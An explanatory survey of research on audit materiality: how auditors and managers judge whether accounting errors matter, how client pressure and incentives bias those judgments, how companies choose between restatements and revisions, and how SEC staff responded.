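Two auditors who share the $30 million threshold but use different methods will disagree in the third year, and again in the fourth with their positions reversed, even if each auditor's own judgment is perfectly stable. If the company kept adding to the error instead of reversing it, the rollover auditor would never object, and after ten years the balance sheet would contain a false liability of $100 million.

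The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) described companies whose errors had built up for so long that removing them all at once would materially distort the current year's income. Some had concluded that they should leave the errors on the balance sheet forever.

The staff's example is an error of $20 a year that reaches $100 after five years. Removing all of it in the fifth year corrects that year's $20, but also puts $80 that belongs to earlier years into the fifth year's income. An auditor using the iron curtain method would not count this $80 as an error, which is the method's main weakness.

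Neither method is always stricter. In another of the staff's examples, a company records $110 of this year's sales in the previous year and $50 of next year's sales in this year. This year's revenue is $60 too low, which is the rollover figure, and customers' unpaid bills at year-end are $50 too high, which is the iron curtain figure. Correcting only the $60 would leave the unpaid bills $110 too high, while correcting only the $50 would leave revenue $110 too low.

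In *The Effect of Quantitative Materiality Approach on Auditors' Adjustment Decisions*, Nelson, Smith and Palmrose (2005) tested whether the way an error is measured affects auditors' decisions to require a correction. They gave 234 auditors eight cases, according to Brennan and Gray. Each auditor saw the proposed corrections in one of two formats that the auditor's firm used, one based on the current year's error and the other on the accumulated total. Auditors were more likely to make the client correct an error when the format made it look larger. This held for errors that differed in size, precision and effect on income.

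Investors never see the auditor's worksheet, so its format cannot affect whether the error would matter to them. Nelson, Smith and Palmrose suggested that auditors require a correction whenever an error is material under either method. The SEC's staff took the same position in 2006. Under this rule, the company in the cookie jar example would have to correct its accounts in the third year. The rule removes disagreement about the method, although auditors still have to agree that $30 million is the right threshold.

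### Reported or normal income

The argument for waiving Enron's $51 million of errors in 1997 was that auditors could measure them against normal income instead of the reported profit of $105 million. The errors would have been below 10% of normal income only if it exceeded $510 million, almost five times the reported profit, and below 5% only if it exceeded $1.02 billion. Joseph Berardino, the chief executive of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, defended the decision by saying "we looked at the total mix", which echoes the Supreme Court's phrase.

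Using normal income is often reasonable, because a threshold based on one year's unusually low profit could force auditors to pursue errors that nobody would care about. But Enron's investors would very likely have cared about a correction that cut reported profit by almost half.

Auditors who are free to use either benchmark can pick the one that suits the client. The table shows three years at the company that usually earns $20 million before tax, one with a one-off charge of $15 million and another with a one-off gain of $20 million.

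| Year | Reported income | 5% of reported income | 5% of normal income | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $20 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| One-off charge | $5 million | $250,000 | $1 million | $1 million |
| One-off gain | $40 million | $2 million | $1 million | $2 million |

An auditor who always takes the higher threshold can defend each year's choice. In the bad year the auditor can point out that the charge was unusual, and in the good year the auditor can say that investors see reported income. Only someone who compared several years would notice that these reasons always led to the more lenient threshold.

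### Errors in the notes

Companies report some figures in their main financial statements and others only in the notes. Libby, Nelson and Hunton studied this difference in 2006, using leases and the cost of employees' stock options. They found that audit partners tolerated more error in a figure when it appeared only in the notes.

The partners may have been right that investors pay less attention to the notes. If so, an error there is less likely to change anyone's decision and is therefore, by definition, less material. However, this leniency makes the notes less reliable, which gives investors a good reason to pay them less attention.

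*The Effects of Uncertainty and Disclosure on Auditors' Fair Value Materiality Decisions* (Griffin, 2010) studied errors in fair values, which are estimates of what an asset would sell for. Auditors tended to require corrections when an estimate was both subjective and imprecise, but not if the client added notes to supplement the figure. A note about uncertainty is useful to investors, but it doesn't correct the number in the accounts, and investors who rely on the main statements may never read it.

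### Evidence of a lean towards the client

A client who objects to a correction is pressing for a particular answer, whereas a worksheet format does not always favour the client. Berardino acknowledged the basic problem in December 2001, shortly after Enron collapsed, when he told a U.S. House committee that "auditors are paid by their clients" whatever work they do. He did not believe that Enron's fees had compromised his firm's independence.

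Few auditors would knowingly change a judgment for money, so a more plausible explanation for why they yield to client pressure is what psychologists call motivated reasoning, the tendency to favour evidence and arguments for a conclusion one already wants. Messier and Schmidt (2018) explain in *Offsetting Misstatements* that people do this only as far as they can find a reasonable justification. Auditors can therefore be expected to resist pressure when an error is clear and the rules are precise, and to give way more often when either leaves room for argument.

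Much of the earlier evidence fits this explanation. In 1982, Bates, Ingram and Reckers found higher thresholds at companies that did not rotate their auditors. A long relationship may help auditors understand the client better, but it is not obvious why that should make the same lawsuit less important to investors. Using records of real audits, Wright and Wright found in 1997 that auditors were less likely to require a correction when the error was subjective. However, a subjective error may not be an error, since the managers' estimate could be better than the auditor's.

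Auditors can waive an adjustment without favouring the client, because materiality has no practical meaning unless they let some errors stand. The 1,424 errors that Icerman and Hillison studied came from three years of audits at 49 manufacturers, or about ten errors per company each year. Client pressure is more likely to matter for errors that auditors could reasonably either adjust or waive.

Earnings forecasts give managers a strong reason to resist a correction. In an experiment Libby and Kinney published in 2000, auditors expected companies to correct less of an error if a full correction would push earnings below analysts' forecasts. SAB 99 recommended the opposite for errors that hide a missed forecast. Ng and Tan found in 2003 that auditors were more likely to correct such an error when accounting standards contained precise guidance about it.

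For *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) asked 253 auditors at one of the five largest firms to describe clients who seemed to be trying to manage their earnings. The auditors recalled 515 attempts. According to Brennan and Gray, auditors were more likely to require a correction if they considered the attempt material. Messier and Schmidt add that auditors corrected fewer of the attempts when the relevant accounting standard was imprecise.

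The finding about materiality offers limited reassurance. Auditors who had let an attempt succeed would naturally remember it as immaterial, because that was their justification for allowing it. The survey also missed any attempts that the auditors had forgotten, preferred not to mention or never noticed.

Even the instruction to consider circumstances can work in the client's favour. Brown found in 2005 that 83 auditors were willing to revise their thresholds in response to circumstances such as those the SEC's staff had listed. But Altiero, Kang and Peecher reported in 2017 that auditors were more likely to consider circumstances that made an error less material than those that made it more material. The SEC's staff had wanted auditors to catch small errors that mattered, but auditors who want to waive a large error can use the same discretion to argue that it is immaterial.

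### Client pressure on 143 German auditors

Messier and Schmidt studied errors that partly cancel each other out. The American company Waste Management had used one-off gains to hide about $490 million of expenses and earlier errors, and the SEC sanctioned its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for allowing it. Under international auditing standards, auditors should not usually offset a material error in one account against an error in another. Offsetting two errors within the same account "may be appropriate", which leaves auditors considerable room for judgment.

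The participants were 143 fully qualified German auditors, including 36 partners, with an average of 14.5 years' experience. They played the partner in charge of auditing a fictional industrial group with a profit of €8.04 million before interest and taxes. Planning materiality was €400,000, and the tolerable misstatement for individual accounts was €200,000. The audit team had found two errors in the client's estimates, one that raised profit and one that lowered it. Each was larger than €400,000, but together they overstated profit by only €120,000. Participants decided how much of each error the client had to correct.

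Messier and Schmidt told some participants that both errors concerned the value of investment properties, and others that one concerned properties and the other concerned customers' unpaid bills. They also varied the pressure from the client. In the version without pressure, the client took up 5% of the partner's time and its managers did not oppose corrections. In the version with pressure, it took up 25%, and its finance chief and chief accountant complained about having to correct "minor issues". A full correction would also make the managers narrowly miss a bonus target.

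A third group faced the same pressure with a larger net error, which was above the tolerable misstatement but still below planning materiality. The table shows how many participants insisted on full correction of both errors.

| Location of the errors | No pressure | Pressure | Pressure and larger net error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same account | 68% | 68% | 70% |
| Different accounts | 96% | 74% | 75% |

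When the errors were in the same account, pressure made no difference. About a third of the auditors did not insist on full correction even when the client was willing to make it. When the errors were in different accounts, almost all the auditors insisted on full correction if there was no pressure, but about a quarter did not if there was. The participants seem to have known the rules, because they rated offsetting errors in different accounts as largely inconsistent with auditing standards.

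The groups were small, so the fall from 96% to 74% is a difference of only five auditors, from 22 out of 23 to 17 out of 23. If pressure had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence for an effect Messier and Schmidt had predicted, but its size is very uncertain.

The article also gives conflicting descriptions of whether the bonus target applied in the version without pressure. If the target applied only in the version with pressure, the result is more troubling, because a bonus at stake should have made auditors stricter.

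Auditors under pressure who saw errors in different accounts still responded to the size of the net error. When it was small, 78% required enough correction to cost the managers their bonus, and when it was larger, 92% did. Messier and Schmidt suggest that auditors found it harder to justify yielding as the error approached planning materiality. This fits motivated reasoning better than a simple willingness to please the client, since the managers wanted their bonus in both cases.

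Messier and Schmidt had made no prediction about experience, but they found that its effect depended on pressure. Each extra year raised an auditor's odds of insisting on full correction by 18% without pressure and lowered them by 15% with pressure. For an auditor who starts with an 80% chance of insisting on full correction, ten more years would raise the chance to about 95% without pressure and lower it to about 44% with pressure.

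The managers' bonuses show a similar pattern. Among auditors under pressure, 30 of the 32 with ten years' experience or less required enough correction to deny the bonus, compared with 7 of the 14 with more than twenty years. Partners were also less likely to deny the bonus than other auditors (65% against 83%).

Messier and Schmidt suggest two explanations. Experience may make auditors better at justifying whatever conclusion they want to reach, whether it is the accurate one or the one the client prefers. Experienced auditors also tend to hold senior positions and gain more from keeping a client. These explanations are hard to separate because partners usually have the most experience. However, in three of the four versions with pressure, auditors with more experience of listed companies were more likely to deny the bonus.

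A follow-up with 31 auditors gives only weak support to the finding about experience. It repeated the version with pressure and the small net error but omitted the client's importance to the partner. When the errors were in different accounts, 81% of auditors insisted on full correction, again below the 96% without pressure. But each extra year of experience lowered the odds of insisting by only 2%, so ten more years would reduce an 80% chance to about 77%.

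Messier and Schmidt describe this effect as qualitatively similar to the original one. However, they compared the new auditors with the no-pressure group from the first experiment, so the finding that experience makes auditors stricter without pressure came from the same people as before. The new data contain very little evidence that experienced auditors yield more under pressure, so the general effect of pressure is better supported than the idea that it affects them more.

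### Random disagreement and a shared lean

Messier and Schmidt's results show why researchers can't tell from the level of consensus alone whether auditors lean towards a client. When the errors were in the same account, two auditors picked at random would agree about 56% of the time on whether to insist on full correction, with or without pressure. Their frequent disagreement did not favour an important client. When the errors were in different accounts, agreement would fall from 92% without pressure to 61% with it, only because some auditors gave way and others did not.

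Random disagreement and shared bias need different remedies. If auditors' thresholds for a company vary randomly around $1 million with a standard deviation of $300,000, the average of 100 auditors will usually be within $60,000 of $1 million, so asking more auditors largely solves the problem of random disagreement. But if pressure raises everyone's threshold by $200,000, the average will be close to $1.2 million however many auditors take part.

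Bias in one direction can also harm investors more than random disagreement. For example, an audit might find ten errors of $100,000 each, five that raise income and five that lower it. If the auditor waives half of them at random, the remaining errors will tend to cancel out. If the auditor waives the five that raise income and corrects the rest, reported income will be $500,000 too high. With a materiality threshold of $1 million, the auditor could defend each waived error, and even their total, as immaterial.

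Differences in framing are harder to classify. The rollover method doesn't favour the client every year, as the cookie jar example shows, but its effect on an auditor is predictable, not random. Before 2006, managers who understood this could choose the method that made their errors look smaller, which could turn a neutral difference in presentation into a bias in the client's favour.

Managers may also adapt to how strict they expect their auditors to be. In a mathematical model that Patterson and Smith published in 2003, managers overstate income less when auditors are cautious. If real managers behave like this, an auditor who favours a client will face more errors and also let more of them through.

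Auditors probably differ in how easily they give way to client pressure. Bernardi and Arnold found that materiality estimates depended partly on auditors' moral judgement, which they measured with a questionnaire about ethical dilemmas. Some disagreement between auditors that looks random could therefore come from differences in how easily they give way to clients.

### Accountability as a remedy

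DeZoort, Harrison and Taylor tested one possible remedy in 2006. They told some auditors that their answers would be anonymous and others that someone would review them. A third group had to justify their answers, and a fourth expected feedback. Auditors who had to justify their answers or expected feedback set stricter, less varied thresholds and put more effort into the task than the other two groups.

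Encouragingly, accountability reduced the disagreement between auditors as well as making them stricter. But stricter judgments aren't necessarily more accurate. An auditor who worries about criticism may set a low threshold simply because it is easier to defend.

Who receives the justification also matters. In many audits that person would be the partner, and the partners in Messier and Schmidt's experiment were more willing than their juniors to let managers have the bonus. An auditor who has to convince such a partner might learn to give the answer the partner prefers. It would be better for auditors to justify their judgments to someone with no stake in keeping the client.

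Kadous, Kennedy and Peecher reported in 2003 on another attempt to make auditors think harder. They found that auditors could become more willing to accept a client's aggressive accounting after assessing its quality. Messier and Schmidt explain that the assessment encouraged auditors to justify what the client wanted. Asking for reasons can therefore backfire if auditors already know which answer they want to support.

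Leaving less room for argument is probably more reliable. Precise guidance had that effect in Ng and Tan's study, and the SEC's staff removed one source of discretion when they required companies to use both the rollover and iron curtain methods. Messier and Schmidt would like standards to give auditors more guidance on what to consider when offsetting errors, but they don't want fixed rules that always allow or forbid it. Their results suggest the present wording has some effect, since auditors who weren't under pressure were much stricter when the errors were in different accounts.

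### From experiments to real audits

Participants in these experiments can't lose a client, so they may resist pressure more easily than they would at work. Reading about an annoyed finance chief is very different from negotiating with one whose company provides a quarter of an auditor's work. But real audits have safeguards that a written case lacks, such as colleagues who check the files and the threat of a lawsuit. Messier and Schmidt acknowledge that auditors would normally know more about the client, and that a bonus is only one of many circumstances that can make a small error material.

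Evidence from practice nevertheless points in the same direction. *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments* examined a large sample of audits that the PCAOB had inspected. Waived adjustments were associated with incentives to meet or beat earnings targets, and with material misstatements. This doesn't prove that auditors gave in to pressure, because companies with such incentives may make more errors of every kind, including some that their auditors never find.

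The real audits also show what happened afterwards, which an experiment that records a single decision cannot. In the year after auditors waived an error, they did more work, charged higher fees and proposed more corrections. They seem to have regarded the error as a warning about the client even though they had judged it immaterial.

Experiments with one or two errors can also miss the bargaining between auditors and clients. Hatfield, Houston, Stefaniak and Usrey found in 2010 that a client's early concession on a small, clear-cut error affected how auditors negotiated over a larger, subjective one. They argued that the concession made auditors feel they should give something back. A manager could exploit this by readily correcting a few trivial mistakes before arguing about the one that determines the manager's bonus. Investors would gain little from those corrections and could lose a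 good deal if the auditor then accepted too small a correction to the larger error.

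## 2005–2026: Managers and regulators on whether past errors need restating

An error that an auditor waived or missed can come to light after a company has published its accounts. Its managers must then decide whether the error was material to accounts that investors have already used. They are judging their own mistake, and their answer determines how prominently they must announce it.

### Three ways to correct an error

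If a past error was material, managers in the United States must reissue the old accounts and file a notice warning investors not to rely on the originals. Accountants call this a "Big R" restatement. If the error was immaterial, managers can choose one of two less conspicuous corrections described by Acito and colleagues, or sometimes leave the error uncorrected.

| Correction | Old figures | This year's income | What investors see |
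|---|---|---|---|
| Reissue ("Big R") | Corrected, labelled as restated | Unaffected | A separate warning notice |
| Revision ("little r") | Corrected, usually without a label | Unaffected | A note in the new accounts |
| Catch-up adjustment | Unchanged | Absorbs the whole correction | A short note, if anything |

Revisions are for errors that were immaterial to each past year but are too large to correct all at once in the current year. Suppose expenses at the company with pre-tax income of $20 million were $450,000 too low in each of the last two years. The $900,000 total is below the 5% threshold of $1 million, so managers can call the error immaterial to both years. But this year's income is only $10 million, and a catch-up adjustment would reduce it by $900,000, or 9%, so the managers would have to revise the old figures instead.

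### What managers stand to lose

A reissue can bring down the share price, attract lawsuits and harm managers' reputations. It can also cost managers money if the company has a clawback provision, which lets it recover their pay after a restatement. Rachel Thompson described a study of this incentive to avoid reissues in *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019). Under the provisions she studied, a reissue could trigger a clawback but a revision could not.

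Thompson found that 45% of revisions exceeded a customary percentage threshold or met at least one of the considerations in SAB 99, such as hiding a missed forecast. This test is fairly easy to meet because an error can qualify in many ways. Under SAB 99, the considerations are factors to weigh, and meeting one does not automatically make an error material.

Stronger evidence comes from comparing companies with and without clawbacks. When an error met this test, companies with clawbacks used a revision 70.1% of the time, against 26.8% for those without. The gap was wider for errors that met fewer criteria, where managers had more room to argue, and at companies where more of the chief executive's pay depended on performance. Companies chose whether to adopt clawbacks, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if some managers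 were protecting their pay.

Investors seem to have cared less whether a correction was called a revision or a reissue. Once Thompson controlled for the materiality criteria, share prices fell about as much in the month of a seemingly material revision as in the month of a reissue. But other news could have affected prices during that month, and over three days Thompson found no significant difference in price changes even between seemingly material and immaterial revisions.

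Managers need their auditor to agree with their decision, and the audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the accounts, can also object. In *Materiality Judgments and the Resolution of Detected Misstatements*, Keune and Johnstone (2012) studied misstatements from 2003 to 2006. They found that audit committees with more financial expertise were less likely to let managers waive material misstatements. Auditors who earned higher fees were also less likely to allow this, which is surprising given how auditors in experiments responded to pressure from important clients. Keune and Johnstone's explanation is that auditors want to protect their reputations, which an error at a large client could badly damage. High fees may also pay for more thorough work.

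Auditors accept some errors that are large enough to look material. In *Audit Partners' Role in Material Misstatement Resolution*, Maksymov, Peecher and colleagues surveyed 462 audit partners, who reported finding material misstatements in about 9% of their public-company audits. The partners waived some of these because of the circumstances.

### The lease errors of 2005

Researchers can rarely compare managers' decisions about past errors, because companies make different mistakes. An exception came in 2005, when many American companies discovered they had accounted for their leases incorrectly. That February, the SEC's chief accountant, Donald Nicolaisen, wrote to an accountants' body setting out the rules. In April alone, 58 companies, mostly retailers and restaurants, disclosed serious weaknesses in their controls over lease accounting, according to Accounting Today's *Lease accounting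 tempest rages on*.

*Materiality Decisions and the Correction of Accounting Errors* (Acito, Burks and Johnson, 2009) studied more than 250 companies that corrected past accounting errors between late 2004 and mid-2006. Some reissued their accounts and others made a catch-up adjustment. Of the benchmarks tested, annual earnings best explained which method a company chose.

Paik, Chung and colleagues (2021) reproduce the sizes of errors that led companies to reissue their financial statements in *Materiality Thresholds*. Apart from the very largest, the errors form a rough bell curve around 5% of earnings, and about a third of them are below 5%.

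The peak suggests that the 5% rule of thumb had some influence. Small errors usually outnumber large ones, so if companies had chosen a correction method at random, the most common reissue would probably have involved a tiny error. Instead, companies seem to have corrected most small errors through catch-up adjustments. But at least some managers did not treat 5% as a strict minimum, since a third of the reissues were for smaller errors.

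The curve leaves out the companies that chose a catch-up adjustment, so it does not show managers' thresholds. If 40 companies found errors of about 3% and 10 of them reissued, while 20 found errors of about 7% and 16 reissued, the curve would show only the 10 and the 16. The reissue rates, 25% and 80%, would be much better evidence of how the size of an error affected the decision.

Some of the spread came from the auditors. Paik and colleagues report that the 2009 study found only minor variations among the Big Four, the four largest audit firms, but that clients of smaller firms were more likely to reissue. The Big Four may have disagreed more about whether a lease restatement proved that a company's controls had a serious weakness. In March 2005, *And Even More on Lease Accounting!* reported a rumour that two of them were treating almost any lease restatement as proof, while the other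 two planned to judge case by case.

Acito and colleagues also found that the earlier actions of other companies played a major role. A restaurant chain with a 3% error might reissue because its competitors had, which might make the chains easier for investors to compare. But because the 250 companies watched one another, their judgments were not independent, and a few early decisions could have set the pattern for the rest.

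The 5% threshold also had much less influence when companies were not admitting a mistake. Paik and colleagues examined 4,335 disclosed changes in accounting estimates, such as how long equipment will last, from 2006 to 2016. Companies must disclose these changes if they are material, yet about 59% were smaller than 5% of pre-tax income, and the number of disclosures did not jump at 5%. Some companies may have volunteered changes they considered immaterial. Even so, how much investors care about $500,000 of income should not depend much on whether the disclosure embarrasses managers.

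### Fewer reissues and more revisions

Reissues have become much rarer since the lease errors. According to Virginia Tech's *Andrew Acito Quoted in Wall Street Journal*, studies found that their number had dropped by more than 80% since 2005. Munter (2022), then the SEC's acting chief accountant, reported in *Assessing Materiality* that revisions rose from about 35% of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020.

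Better controls may explain part of the change, because companies that catch errors early have smaller ones to correct. But managers may also have become more willing to call an error immaterial. Audit Analytics (2010) noted that some observers believed the SEC had relaxed its materiality standards in 2008. That year an SEC advisory committee worried that too many small restatements were confusing investors and delaying more useful information.

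Preeti Choudhary, Kenneth Merkley and Katherine Schipper studied errors that managers had called immaterial. Audit Analytics' *Literature Review* summarises an early version of their work, which covered 2,385 such errors from October 2008 to December 2014. Over that period, the frequency of immaterial errors rose from 4% to 9%, while that of material errors fell from 3.2% to 1.5%. The combined frequency rose from 7.2% to 10.5%, so companies were correcting more errors but calling fewer of them material. The immaterial errors were much smaller on average than the material ones, but the two size ranges overlapped.

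In the published version of *Immaterial Error Corrections and Financial Reporting Reliability*, Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2021) found that share prices fell modestly when companies corrected immaterial errors. Companies that made these corrections were also more likely to report further errors, including material ones, and control weaknesses. Choudhary told the Eller College of Management (2021) that immaterial errors were "an equal or better indicator" of potential problems than errors that led to restatements.

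The managers may still have labelled the errors correctly. A $200,000 mistake may be too small to change anyone's view of a company's profits, yet still be a useful sign that its bookkeeping is poor. Materiality judgments mostly concern the amount, so a manager can judge the amount correctly and still leave investors without a warning they would have wanted.

*The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments*, by the same three researchers, raises a similar problem. It links waived adjustments to later trouble, and it also reports that auditors who waived more of the errors they had found were less likely to resign. Waiving an error may help an auditor stay on good terms with a client, or auditors may be more willing to waive errors for clients they already meant to keep.

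### What managers told the SEC

Managers' reasoning about an error is normally private, but the SEC's staff sometimes ask for it and later publish the correspondence. They wrote to the food company Sara Lee about catch-up adjustments that had reduced its 2009 income by $12 million. In a 13-page analysis, Sara Lee acknowledged that the errors exceeded 5% of net income in several periods but concluded that they would not have influenced a reasonable person, and the staff asked nothing more.

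Acito and colleagues read 108 of these exchanges. Companies disclosed 2,748 corrections of supposedly immaterial errors between 2009 and 2015, and the staff asked for an explanation of about 4% of them. The rate fell from 8.2% in 2009 to 1.6% in 2015. The staff tended to ask about larger errors, so these cases were harder than most.

The errors were often far above the rule of thumb. In half of the explanations that compared the error with earnings, managers acknowledged a misstatement of at least 23.7% of earnings in one period, and in three-quarters they acknowledged at least 7.9%. Managers rarely mentioned a numerical cut-off, relying instead on a wide range of arguments.

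| Managers' argument | Share of the 108 cases |
|---|---|
| The error had little effect on key business measures | 47% |
| The benchmark was abnormally low in that period | 31% |
| The error had little effect on the company's own adjusted earnings | 22% |
| The error did not affect cash | 19% |
| The share price did not react | 17% |
| Analysts leave the item out of their forecasts | 13% |
| The auditor agrees that the error is immaterial | 9% |

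Albany International admitted that its error exceeded 10% of net income but pointed out that it was less than 3% of an adjusted earnings figure the company emphasised to investors. Viavi Solutions had an error of $1.5 million, or 5.7% of its net loss. Viavi argued that the loss would have been $55.3 million without a one-off gain of $29.0 million, and that the error was only 2.7% of that larger loss.

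Such arguments can be abused in the same way as an auditor's choice between reported and normal income. Acito and colleagues checked 69 quarters and years in which managers had called a benchmark abnormally low. In 12 of them (17%), the claim was doubtful because the benchmark was at least as high as its average over the previous three years and the company was not close to breaking even. A comparison with the periods just before and after raised the number of doubtful claims to 18 (26%).

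However, managers did not seem to hide the worst periods, since the errors in the quarters and years they left out were about as large as those in the periods they included. In about 41% of the explanations, managers conceded that at least one of the SAB 99 considerations counted against the company, and in eight cases they admitted that the error had increased their own pay.

### How SEC staff responded

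The staff questioned the managers' analysis in 17 of the 108 cases. In ten they only wanted more detail, and in the other seven they openly disagreed with the managers' conclusion.

| What the staff objected to | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Operating cash flow changed from positive to negative | Staff accepted the managers' view |
| 59% and 26% of a quarterly earnings measure | Staff did not reply |
| 222% and 33% of net income in two quarters | Company filed a warning to investors |
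| 39% of quarterly net income | Staff accepted the managers' view |
| 33% of annual tax expense | Staff accepted the managers' view |
| 93% of the cash balance | Company refused to file a warning, and staff dropped the matter |
| More than 5% of annual earnings per share | Staff accepted the managers' view |

Only one of the 108 exchanges therefore ended with a warning to investors. The staff were not consistent about size. They objected to an error just above 5% of annual earnings per share, but did not object to errors at many other companies that were as large as those in the table. They also never disputed a claim that a benchmark was abnormally low, even when the claim was doubtful.

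Some of these differences may have been justified, for example because a company barely broke even in one quarter. Nobody has tested whether two members of the SEC's staff would judge the same letter alike, or whether one of them would judge it the same way twice.

Managers admitted that a SAB 99 consideration counted against the company in about 53% of the explanations that the staff challenged, compared with 13% of the rest. The staff were not significantly more likely to challenge explanations that omitted a consideration. If this holds generally, managers are less likely to be challenged if they leave out an awkward fact than if they admit it. However, the evidence is thin because it rests on 17 challenges. The two percentages also imply that only about 19% of all explanations contained an admission, which is hard to reconcile with the 41% reported elsewhere in the article.

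The study also found signs that auditors apply a looser standard to errors in past years. When companies revised earlier years, the error exceeded 5% of earnings in 25.9% of those years. When they made a catch-up adjustment, the correction exceeded 5% of the current year's earnings 12.6% of the time. Companies use revisions partly because the total error is large, so the two groups are not strictly comparable. But a Big Four partner confirmed to the researchers that auditors are more lenient about past years, and attributed this to the SEC wanting fewer formal restatements.

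### The 2022 statement on objectivity

In March 2022 Munter asked managers, auditors and audit committees to judge past errors more objectively. He said some analyses his office had seen appeared "biased toward supporting an outcome" that avoided reissuing financial statements. He told companies to set aside the possible effects on executives' pay, the share price and their own reputations, since none of these is relevant to whether a reasonable investor would care about the error.

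Munter also rejected several common arguments. Some companies claimed that investors ignored certain parts of the accounts, but that reasoning could excuse almost any error in those parts. Others argued that an error was immaterial because many companies had made it, or because another error offset it. Munter said adjusted earnings could supplement an analysis based on the official accounts but could not replace it, a position that would have weakened Albany's case. He added that the larger the error, the harder it is for circumstances to make it immaterial.

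This is stricter than the staff's earlier practice. From 2009 to 2015, they let many companies argue that investors looked at other figures, and they accepted large errors because of the circumstances. The statement gives the views of the SEC's accounting staff and has no legal force, but audit firms take notice of it. In January 2026, Grant Thornton listed it with SAB 99 and SAB 108 among the guidance relevant to errors in published accounts.

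The statement targets bias, so it could reduce disagreement caused by managers' incentives, but it does much less to resolve disagreement between people who are already trying to be fair. The law firm Akin Gump wrote in *Coming to Terms with Materiality Judgments for SEC Financial Statements* (2022) that Munter's remarks "do not suggest new insights" into how the reasonable investor thinks.

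## 2013–2026: The thresholds auditors use and what investors make of them

Investors could not easily check whether auditors and managers were judging errors objectively, because hardly anybody outside an audit saw the threshold. Researchers rarely saw it either, so they asked auditors about invented companies or worked backwards from published corrections, which reflect what managers wanted as well as what auditors thought. From 2013 researchers began to see real thresholds and could check whether auditors simply take 5% of pre-tax income. They have found it harder to establish whether investors would choose the same thresholds.

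### Manuals, audit reports and inspection files

Eilifsen and Messier (2015), in *Materiality Guidance of the Major Public Accounting Firms*, compared the internal guidance of eight of the largest US audit firms. The firms recommended much the same benchmarks and percentages and largely agreed on which errors were clearly trivial. The manuals that Steinbart collected in Detroit in the early 1980s had differed considerably, so the big firms may have converged since.

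Similar manuals still leave room for different thresholds. *The effect of audit materiality disclosures on investors' decision making* (Christensen, Eilifsen and colleagues, 2020) puts the range that firms allow at 3% to 10% of pre-tax income. For the company that earns $20 million, that is $600,000 to $2 million. Eilifsen and Messier also found that firms differed in how they allow for errors their tests may have missed. If two firms each set a $1 million threshold and find $800,000 of errors, one might worry that undiscovered errors take the total over $1 million, while the other might be satisfied.

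In 2013 the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) issued a standard that made auditors of listed companies publish their thresholds, and the Dutch standard setter followed in 2014. The PCAOB and the international auditing board decided not to require this. European Union law requires auditors to give the threshold to the company's audit committee instead.

American thresholds stayed private, but the PCAOB sees them when it inspects audits. *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2019) used documents from 4,284 yearly audits of 2,150 clients, which the eight largest firms had submitted for inspections between 2005 and 2015. The PCAOB chooses audits that it suspects of having deficiencies, so the sample may not represent all audits. The researchers tested for this and thought it unlikely to affect their results, though they could not rule it out.

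### How far real thresholds vary

Pre-tax income was the most common benchmark in the inspection files, according to Christensen and colleagues. Auditors used it in 59.7% of cases and set their thresholds at an average of 5.31% of it, with a standard deviation of 1.24 percentage points. If those percentages follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them lie between 4.1% and 6.6%. On that assumption, roughly 96% of these auditors would have thresholds below the $1.5 million error at the company with $20 million of income, where the error is 7.5% of income.

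That is less than half the variation that Bernardi and Arnold found in their simulated audit. Auditors at work can consult the firm's manual and last year's file, and a colleague may review the threshold. But the inspection files cannot be used to measure consensus, because each client had one audit firm at a time, so no two firms set a threshold for the same accounts. The figure of 1.24 points also leaves out disagreement about which benchmark to use, and changing the benchmark can triple a threshold.

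Choudhary and colleagues found that pre-tax income, revenue and total assets together explained about 90% of the variation in thresholds measured in dollars. How much each figure mattered depended on the client's circumstances, including its financial performance. Auditors also differed in the percentages they applied and in how they adjusted the benchmark. The researchers concluded that auditors do not simply set thresholds at 5% of pre-tax income.

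Explaining 90% of the variation is less precise than it sounds. Large companies have much larger thresholds than small ones under almost any sensible rule, so measures of size are bound to explain most of the variation. The unexplained 10% can still mean large differences in dollars. If thresholds across all clients had a standard deviation of $10 million, the differences that size did not explain would have a standard deviation of about $3.2 million (10 × √0.1).

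### Loose thresholds and later restatements

A threshold of $2 million might be strict for a large bank but very loose for a small restaurant chain. To compare such different clients, Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper used the thresholds in the inspection files to work out a normal range for each client, then located the auditor's threshold within that range. They found the ranges consistent with the firms' manuals. In a simplified example, a threshold of $2.5 million is three-quarters of the way up a normal range of $1 million to $3 million. Dwyer, Brennan and Kirwan (2022), in *Audit Materiality and Audit Effort*, explain that the ranking had ten equal categories from strictest to loosest, with the loosest lying outside the normal range.

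Auditors with looser thresholds worked fewer hours, charged lower fees and proposed smaller corrections. The loosest thresholds were also associated with more restatements. Eller College of Management's *Eller Accounting Professor Interviewed on Materiality and Financial Reporting* quotes the researchers as putting the restatement rate for audits with the loosest thresholds nearly 6 percentage points higher. The rate for the whole sample was 3%.

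That implies a rate of 8% to 9% in the loosest group. If each category contains a tenth of the audits, the group has about 428 audits and 34 to 39 restatements, compared with 13 at the average rate. The relative difference is large, but more than 90% of the companies in the group did not restate.

The obvious explanation is that an auditor with a high threshold tests less and misses errors that somebody finds later, which fits well with the lower hours and fees. But a careless auditor might choose a high threshold and also do poor work for other reasons. A client in trouble could also produce the same pattern, because the usual benchmarks work badly for companies near break-even, and such companies may keep worse books. Researchers could separate these explanations better if an audit firm changed its guidance for all its clients at once, since the change would have little to do with any one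 client.

The smaller corrections are weaker evidence that auditors missed errors. Firms commonly set the cut-off for clearly trivial errors as a percentage of the overall threshold. At 5%, an auditor with a $1 million threshold lists errors above $50,000, while one with a $3 million threshold lists only those above $150,000. If both auditors found a $100,000 error, only the first would list it.

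Restatements are an imperfect measure too, because they include only errors that someone discovered and managers agreed were material. If companies with lenient auditors also find it easier to call past errors immaterial, the loosest group could have more material errors than its restatements show.

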